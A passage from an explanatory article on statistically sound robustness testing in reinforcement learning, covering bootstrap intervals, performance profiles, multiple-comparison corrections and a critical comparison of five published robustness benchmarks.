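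Pooling disturbance sizes doesn't turn a robustness test into such a collection. If ten policies from method A all score close to the method's curve, ten of their 50 scores across the five sizes are near 12%, all from the 20-centimetre jump. Removing the lowest quarter deletes all ten and two from the 15-centimetre jump. The result then describes only medium-sized disturbances.

### Resampling the right unit

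Agarwal and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a stratified version of the bootstrap described earlier. They resample the N scores of each task separately, so every task keeps its share of the data. They then combine the draws from all tasks, calculate the interquartile mean or another summary, and repeat this, typically 50,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

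Agarwal and colleagues checked the method with 200 runs of one algorithm on each Atari game. With ten runs on each of the 26 games, about 95% of the intervals contained the value calculated from all 200 runs, which matched the target. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. For the mean score on a single game, they advise at least 20 to 30 runs, though on many games fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the 200-run value even with 30.

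The bootstrap fails for a single task with three seeds. On average, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) contains only the lowest score, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled means is the lowest score. Likewise, the upper end of the interval is the highest score. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this "95% interval" contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

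Very cautious methods need too many runs to be a practical alternative. In the DQN experiment from the first section, where about 5% of runs end very badly, Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. An interval that assumes almost nothing about the distribution contained the true mean with ten runs, but it needed up to 1,000 runs to detect a difference from another algorithm, whereas the bootstrap needed 30.

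For a degradation curve, the stratified bootstrap should be changed to draw whole policies, each with its complete set of scores. Drawing scores separately for each game is correct in Atari because every game has its own trained policies. In a robustness test, the same policies usually face every disturbance size, and a good policy may score well at all of them. Drawing separately at each size treats these scores as independent. If differences between policies were the same at ten sizes, the interval for the average over the curve would be about √10, or 3.2, times too narrow.

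### Showing every policy

A performance profile, another tool that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, displays the whole distribution of scores. For each possible score τ, it plots the share of runs that scored higher than τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs).

Among the eight policies above, 88% score above 50, half score above 75 and 13% score above 90. The median is the score at which the profile falls to one half. If scores can't be negative, the area under the profile is the mean. The failed policy causes the early drop from 100% to 88%.

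If one method's profile lies above another's everywhere, a larger share of its runs exceeds any given score. Profiles often cross, for example when one method produces more excellent policies but also more failures. A robustness test needs a separate profile for each important disturbance size, because a pooled profile would not show whether low scores came from weak policies or hard disturbances.

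Pinto and colleagues used percentile plots, which contain the same information with the axes swapped. They trained 50 policies per method and task, sorted them by final reward, and plotted reward against percentile, so the worst policies are on the left and the best on the right. They made one set of plots without disturbance and another with a newly trained adversary pushing the robot.

These plots lead to a different conclusion from their table of each method's best policy. In the table, the best hopping policy from ordinary training averaged 3,614, slightly more than the 3,590 of RARL's best. Across all the policies, however, Pinto and colleagues report significant gains for RARL on this robot. The table's standard deviations, 2.16 and 7.4, each describe one selected policy, so they don't measure how much 50 policies differ.

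With 25 policies or fewer, a dot for each policy is usually clearer than a smooth profile. The tester can add a summary that keeps the failures:

- The share of policies below a stated minimum. One of the eight policies is below 20%, and the exact 95% interval for this share runs from 0.3% to 53%, so eight policies say little about how common failures are.
- The mean of the worst quarter, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest for the hardest tasks. Here it is (5 + 62) / 2 = 33.5%.
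- The average shortfall from a target, which they call the optimality gap. With a target of 80%, the shortfalls are 75, 18, 10, 6, 2 and three zeros, so the average is about 14 points.

The probability of improvement is the estimated chance that a new policy from one method will outscore a new policy from another. The tester compares every policy of the first method with every policy of the second, counts a win for the first as 1 and a tie as ½, then takes the average over all comparisons. If method X's policies score 60, 70 and 80 and method Y's score 50, 65 and 75, X wins 6 of the 9 comparisons, so the estimate is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

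Agarwal and colleagues applied probability of improvement to published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Several claimed improvements had only a 50 to 70% chance of holding in a given comparison, and one had a 40 to 50% chance. The measure doesn't account for the size of each win, however. A method that wins by 1 point in 90% of comparisons and loses by 80 points in the rest has a probability of improvement of 0.9, although its average is 7.1 points lower. A robustness claim therefore also needs to report the difference in means and the failures.

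### Many disturbance sizes, one set of policies

The points on a degradation curve are not independent if the same trained policies are tested at every size of dynamics change. If one method got a lucky batch of training seeds, its whole curve may be too high. For two equally good methods compared at ten sizes, the chance that the first scores higher at all ten is about 0.1% if new policies are trained for each size, but it can approach 50% if the same policies are used throughout and differences between them persist across sizes. The training seed is therefore the unit of analysis for the whole curve as well as for each point.

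Testing for a difference at every size also creates more chances for a false finding. If the methods are equal, ten independent tests at the 95% level produce at least one false finding 40% of the time. Testing the same policies at every size usually lowers this risk, but it remains above 5%. Comparing every pair among three methods at ten sizes requires 30 tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for comparisons of several algorithms. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so ten tests each need 99.5% confidence. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests share policies. But it widens the intervals, raising their multiplier from 2.31 to 3.83 with five seeds per method and from 2.01 to 2.94 with 25.

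Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

It is often better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as success after a 10-centimetre jump or the area under the curve up to 15 cm. For the area, the tester calculates one value from each policy's curve and compares the two groups of values with Welch's test. With only one test, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. The rest of the curve can still show where the methods differ, without separate claims of significance.

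Patterson et al. and Agarwal et al. both prefer reporting an interval for the difference to stating only that a result is significant. With enough runs, even a very small difference can be significant, while a test with few runs can miss a large one. In the Atari data, one method's advantage over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more. An interval such as "−4 to 20 points" shows that the test couldn't rule out a substantial advantage. A p-value just below the usual limit of 0.05 also deserves caution, because simulations cited by Patterson et al. suggest that the true error rate at 0.05 may be as high as 26%.

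The band around a curve usually applies to each point separately, so a 95% band contains the whole true curve less than 95% of the time. A gap between two bands is therefore weaker evidence at a size picked by looking along the curves than at a size chosen beforehand.

If two curves cross, the report should give the range in which each method leads. Ashlag and colleagues similarly plotted the success rate for every episode length in their grid-world tests, because a single time limit could have given a misleading ranking.

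### What to put next to the result

Readers need the following information to interpret a robustness result:

- the disturbance, with its size in physical units, direction, timing and duration
- the starting states, and whether every policy used the same ones
- the number of training seeds per method and of test episodes per policy at each size
- whether the policies sampled their actions or used the mean action
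- the nominal score of each method, and how the researchers chose its settings
- the difference between the methods, with an interval based on training seeds
- the main comparison, and whether the researchers chose it in advance
- the score of every policy at every size, in a table or data file.

These details matter most when studies disagree. Ashlag and colleagues state only in an appendix that every episode of their pushing test began in the same state and that their wall consisted of three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide. Eysenbach and Levine also used a fixed start and three blocks of that width, but placed the blocks elsewhere. The wall's length therefore can't explain why the two studies give such different impressions of policy entropy, but its position relative to the puck's route might. Because the start was fixed, the comparison across the 25 seeds covers only one starting state.

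A results sentence can include the most important items. This one uses invented numbers:

> When the puck jumped 10 cm in a random direction halfway to the goal, policies trained with the bonus succeeded in 71% of episodes and policies trained without it in 54%, a difference of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 29, Welch's method). Without the jump, the success rates were 95% and 96%, respectively. We trained each method with 15 seeds and ran each policy for one episode from each of the same 100 starting states. We chose the main comparison in advance.

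## What do published robustness benchmarks prescribe?

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and test rules. Researchers who use one don't have to choose every disturbance and score, and their results are easier to compare. Published robustness benchmarks describe their disturbances in detail, but several leave the starting states, episode counts or training seeds to the user.

### Physics that stays constant through an episode

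*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common test because each paper on the subject was using its own. One varied a video game, another changed two running robots, and a third used mazes. The first version of the paper has six tasks, of which four are classic exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two are simulated robots, a hopper and a cheetah. Only three of the six are continuous-control tasks, since the others have discrete actions.

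Each task has three versions. The default version has fixed physics. The random version draws each physical parameter from a range around its default at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws from outside that range. For a pendulum with a default length of 1, the random range is 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme version uses 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5. The parameters never change within an episode.

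Packer and colleagues trained policies on each of the three versions and tested every policy on all three, for 1,000 episodes per test. They chose a method's settings by its success on the version it had trained on, which avoids tuning on unfamiliar physics. They repeated the procedure, including the search for settings, five times with new seeds. The spread between repetitions therefore includes chance variation from both tuning and training, which few studies measure.

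The score is a success rate with a stated criterion for each task, such as walking 20 metres. "Default" means training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" combines three harder tests: from default to random, from default to extreme, and from random to extreme. These are the average success rates, in percent, of policies without memory:

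| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2 | 8 | 2 |

EPOpt varies the physics during training and, after an initial phase, learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. It helped PPO but made A2C, another ordinary algorithm, perform much worse, so the benefit of a robust training method can depend on the algorithm it is used with.

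Packer and colleagues conclude that only PPO with EPOpt beat the ordinary algorithms. That is true for the first two scores, but plain A2C has the highest extrapolation score. It leads PPO with EPOpt by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so five repetitions are too few to establish which extrapolates better.

Only extrapolation measures robustness to unfamiliar physics, because interpolation uses the same range of dynamics in training and testing. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three success rates (the cube root of their product), so a policy with rates of 80%, 60% and 0% scores 0, although its ordinary average is 47%.

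A year later, Zhao and colleagues tested simulated walkers separately on new starting states and new physics, and found that new physics reduced performance much more. Researchers kept using one-off tests after both studies. In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues still found no standard benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, so they built RRLS to provide one.

RRLS has six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Four involve walking or running robots, one involves a humanoid that has to stand up, and one involves a pole on a cart. Each task has ranges for one, two or three parameters, except the pole task, which has at most two. The test program divides the ranges into a regular grid and runs the policy at every grid point, keeping the parameters constant during each episode. Users can choose how fine the grid is or use the default. In their own experiments, Zouitine and colleagues trained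 ten policies per method, ran each for five episodes per grid point, and reported the average and worst-case scores.

The ranges limit what these scores can show. The hopper's torso normally has a mass of 3.53, but RRLS varies it from 0.1 to 3.0, according to the published list. Every torso in the test is lighter than normal, so the scores don't show how a policy handles a heavy load, and the nominal score needs a separate test. The four-legged robot's torso ranges from about a third of its normal mass to nine times it. The faults averaged over one of these grids are therefore not equally plausible.

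Domain randomisation had the best average performance, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance on four of the five tasks. Scores are scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. On the standing task, the worst-case scores were 1.0 ± 3.3 for M2TD3 and 0.0 ± 2.3 for ordinary training. If these spreads are standard deviations over the ten policies, the difference of 1.0 has a standard error of about 1.3 and could easily be due to chance. On the four-legged robot, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.14, so M2TD3's advantage there is clear.

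### Sudden pushes, noise and new obstacles

Glossop and colleagues' tests in the safe-control-gym benchmark include a disturbance in the middle of an episode, the two-step push on the cart and pole described earlier. The supplement adds a small flying robot that must follow a circle with a radius of half a metre. Episodes last up to 250 steps, and each result is an average over 25 episodes.

The starting state varied during training, but every test episode used the same one, "for fairness and consistency". When the push is also fixed, the 25 episodes can differ only if the policy samples its actions or the test adds noise. The main text doesn't state how many trained policies produced the test results, although the training curves average ten runs. Anyone comparing methods therefore still has to choose the number of training seeds, and probably a wider set of starting states.

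Their main finding is that policies withstood disturbed actions best. They also report that methods designed for robustness had no consistent advantage over ordinary PPO and SAC. The ranking of methods changed with the task. Domain randomisation did best in most of the supplement's tests on the pole but had no clear lead on the flying robot. Two methods that train on the worst part of the return distribution ranked in opposite order on the two tasks.

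Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, has far more tasks and more flexible timing. Its tasks range from simple games to robot hands, humanoids and teams of cooperating robots. A disturbance can act at every step, at fixed intervals, at random times or once per episode, either during training or only during testing. In one new task, a second robot arm obstructs the first while the first works on a door. This task comes closest to the obstacle tests described earlier, though a moving arm is a different problem from a wall. The paper's experiments don't include it.

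Only a small share of the more than sixty tasks have changed dynamics. The lists of examples include changed dynamics for ten MuJoCo tasks, among them *Pusher*, and the text describes changed surroundings for a set of robot-arm tasks. For the other tasks, including a second pushing task with a Fetch robot arm, the lists contain only disturbed observations, actions and rewards.

In their experiments with changed dynamics, Gu and colleagues applied the changes during both training and testing. The method OMPO performed much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's body changed shape, than when these stayed constant. This shows that varying physics makes learning harder, but not how a policy trained on normal physics would perform under changed physics. The benchmark can test that with a setting that introduces disturbances only after training. Gu and colleagues used this setting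 for noise in the observations and actions of a running cheetah, where PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise grew.

Even with published code, it can be unclear when the dynamics change. In one example, the strength of gravity is 14.715 + 4.905 × sin(0.5i), where i is the episode number in the code but the training step number in the text. Gravity stays constant through an episode if i counts episodes, but rises and falls about every 13 steps if i counts training steps. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check which version the program runs.

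*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the benchmarks, defines 22 tasks for a simulated human body with 416 muscles: six about keeping a posture, six about moving around, and ten about dealing with terrain or objects. Its robustness test adds noise to the actions, adds noise to the observations, or multiplies the muscles' forces by random factors. The test uses five sizes of each perturbation, starting at zero.

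Some of the tasks involve hurdles, stairs or stepping stones, but policies train on these, so handling them tests skill. Adding a new obstacle to a familiar route would test robustness, but the three standard disturbances don't include new obstacles or sudden pushes.

Support for the central tests in this subject is therefore uneven. Safe-control-gym can apply a brief push directly, and Robust-Gymnasium has the timing controls for one. RRLS tests constant physics by default, but its interface lets a program change parameters during an episode. It also includes sets of forces for an adversary to apply at every step. A tester who wants to move a puck at step 20, or put a wall in front of it, still has to specify and code that disturbance. *Pusher* in Robust-Gymnasium would be a reasonable place to start.

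### How the scores are calculated

Ou and colleagues score robustness by the area under the curve of success rate against disturbance size, scaled from 0 to 100. They average this area over the tasks and the three kinds of disturbance. The two strongest methods were DepRL, which explores in a way suited to muscles, and DynSyn-SAC, a version of SAC that gives the muscle actions more structure:

| Score | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
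|---|---|---|
| Success in the training environment (%) | **52.0** | 48.4 |
| Area with action noise | 46.7 | **53.1** |
| Area with observation noise | **43.4** | 38.1 |
| Area with changed muscle force | 34.8 | **39.8** |
| Average area | 41.6 | **43.7** |

DynSyn-SAC succeeds more often in the training environment, but DepRL has a higher average robustness score. The difference is only 2 points, and which method scores higher depends on the disturbance, so it would be too broad to conclude that DepRL is more robust. Ou and colleagues warn that their results don't establish statistical dominance.

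The area averages success across disturbance sizes, so it doesn't measure how much success drops. With five evenly spaced sizes, the undisturbed success rate gets an eighth of the weight. A policy that always succeeds undisturbed and always fails when disturbed scores 12.5, while one that succeeds 40% of the time at every size scores 40. Plain SAC and PPO scored 11.4 and 3.1, but they succeeded in only 12.8% and 3.4% of episodes in the training environment, so their low scores mostly show that they hadn't learned the tasks.

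Ou and colleagues also define success inconsistently. In the main text, the body must complete the task, stay alive and stay safe. According to the appendix, some tasks count as successes if the body passes a threshold at any point in the episode, with no separate rule against falling afterwards. Someone testing recovery from a push would need to add such a rule.

Glossop and colleagues' main score has a similar weakness. At each step, the policy earns a reward near 1 if the pole is close to its target and near 0 if it is far away. The score is the total reward divided by the length of that episode, so a policy that earns 0.8 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.8, while one that earns 0.7 per step for all 250 steps scores 0.7. Dividing by 250 in both cases would give 0.06 and 0.7. Their plots still show steep falls in score under strong disturbances, so the effect may be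 small in practice, but a count of dropped poles would show whether it is.

Robust-Gymnasium has no single score. Gu and colleagues mostly report performance in the original environment and mention the average, the worst case and the mean of the worst episodes as alternatives. They normally use "post-training" to mean that the disturbance appears only in the test, but in one appendix experiment it refers to policies trained with disturbed rewards and tested without disturbance. Readers therefore have to check each experiment to know what a score measures.

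### What remains for the user to decide

Zouitine and colleagues list three causes of variable results: random seeds, starting states, and the set of test environments. The evaluation function in their benchmark, RRLS, standardises only the test environments. Two groups could use the same grid of environments with different starting states and numbers of seeds, and both could correctly say they had used RRLS.

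Gu and colleagues leave even more to the user, who chooses the size and timing of the disturbance, the starting states and the number of episodes. They suggest moving from random to adversarial disturbances and from simple to complex robots, and they give example values, such as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Their own experiments used three training seeds for single robots, which can reveal only very large differences, and five for teams, with the same seeds for every method. They describe this as a compromise between rigour and the computation required, and plan to add more seeds.

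One of Robust-Gymnasium's disturbances is also hard to standardise because it uses a language model, which receives the robot's state and recent rewards and returns a slightly altered state. The result depends on which language model the tester uses and on its responses, which can change from day to day, so repeating a test exactly would require saving all of them.

The protocol from Packer and colleagues leaves the fewest choices open. It specifies parameter ranges, success criteria, a procedure for choosing settings, and the number of test episodes, but it covers only changes in physics that stay constant through an episode. Ou and colleagues also specify disturbance sizes and the conditions for success, but anyone claiming that one method beats another still has to measure how uncertain the difference is across training seeds.

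### Should everyone use the same benchmark?

The best argument for a common benchmark is that small differences between tests can make results impossible to compare, even within one paper. In addition to their main benchmark, Ou and colleagues compared DepRL with MuscleMimic, a method that imitates recorded human movement, on five tasks. The comparison is fair because both methods faced the same disturbance distributions, disturbance sizes and success conditions. MuscleMimic did better at standing, jumping, walking and running but never succeeded on the stairs, even with no disturbance. However, the condition for a successful jump was easier than in the main benchmark, so DepRL's jumping scores in the two tests are not comparable, and Ou and colleagues treat them as separate results.

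Tests that researchers build for their own method can also favour that method. Gu and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate robust methods in one-off environments that may be too narrow or too closely fitted to the proposed algorithm. Running several methods on the same suite makes this bias easier to detect. Tests on RRLS, for example, revealed RARL's poor average performance, described in the first section.

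The objection is that researchers may then all fit their methods to the same disturbances. Some of the apparent improvement would be luck, as it is when a researcher picks the best of ten settings. If fifty equally robust methods each get a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. Retraining that method with new seeds and testing it again would remove this bias.

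Repeating a test with new seeds can't correct for a method's specialisation in one disturbance. If every torso in the test is lighter than normal, a method can become very good at controlling light torsos and look robust on every repeat, and only a different disturbance would expose the weakness.

The choice of parameter ranges can also give some methods an advantage. RRLS took its ranges from the experiments that introduced M2TD3. M2TD3 and domain randomisation train on variations of the same parameters that the test varies. Ordinary training uses only the normal values, and NR-MDP trains against disturbed actions. Part of M2TD3's lead may therefore come from having trained on variations of the tested parameters. The result is still fair for an engineer who knows in advance which parameters will vary, but it is weak evidence of robustness to anything else.

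The bias can also disadvantage a method. Packer and colleagues chose their ranges so that PPO, trained on the default physics, struggled at the corners of the random range and failed completely at the farthest corners of the extreme one. This was bound to lower PPO's extrapolation score. A2C scored about 15 points higher, but some of that gap may exist because the ranges were chosen around PPO's failures and not A2C's.

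If researchers fit their methods to a published benchmark, changing how they use it is better than returning to private tests. They can tune on a private test's disturbance just as easily, and nobody else has results to compare. Researchers could report the standard benchmark together with a disturbance of another type. For example, if the benchmark uses a grid of masses and friction values, they could add a mid-episode push or a wall. Benchmark maintainers could also publish one set of disturbances for development and release the final set only after researchers have submitted their trained policies.

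The table summarises the five protocols. The row on test episodes gives the number per trained policy in each test condition, where the source makes this clear.

| | Packer and colleagues | Glossop and colleagues | Zouitine and colleagues (RRLS) | Gu and colleagues (Robust-Gymnasium) | Ou and colleagues (*MSK-Bench*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6, half with continuous actions | Pole on a cart, flying robot | 6 in MuJoCo | Over 60 | 22 with a 416-muscle body |
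| Disturbances | Physical parameters | Noise, steps, brief pushes, waves, parameters | Physical parameters, adversarial forces | Observations, rewards, actions, physics, surroundings | Action noise, observation noise, muscle force |
| Mid-episode shock | No | Yes | User can program one | Timing controls available | Not in the standard test |
| New obstacle | No | No | No | Interfering arm in one task | Not in the standard test |
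| Starting states | Reset every episode | One fixed state | No rule in the main text | No general rule | Set for each task |
| Test episodes | 1,000 | 25 | 5 per grid point | 10 for OMPO, no general rule | 50 per point in one side study |
| Training seeds | 5 | Not given for the tests | 10 | 3, or 5 for teams | Main results are point estimates |
| Score | Success rate | Return divided by episode length | Average and worst-case return | Usually return, no single rule | Area under the success curve |
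| Main finding | Extrapolation harder than interpolation | Disturbed actions easiest to handle | M2TD3 best in the worst case, domain randomisation on average | Existing methods often fall short | Ranking depends on task and disturbance |
| Left to the user | Changes during an episode | Seeds, wider starts | Starts, seeds, fineness of the grid | Sizes, timing, starts, episodes, score | Sudden changes, uncertainty of differences |
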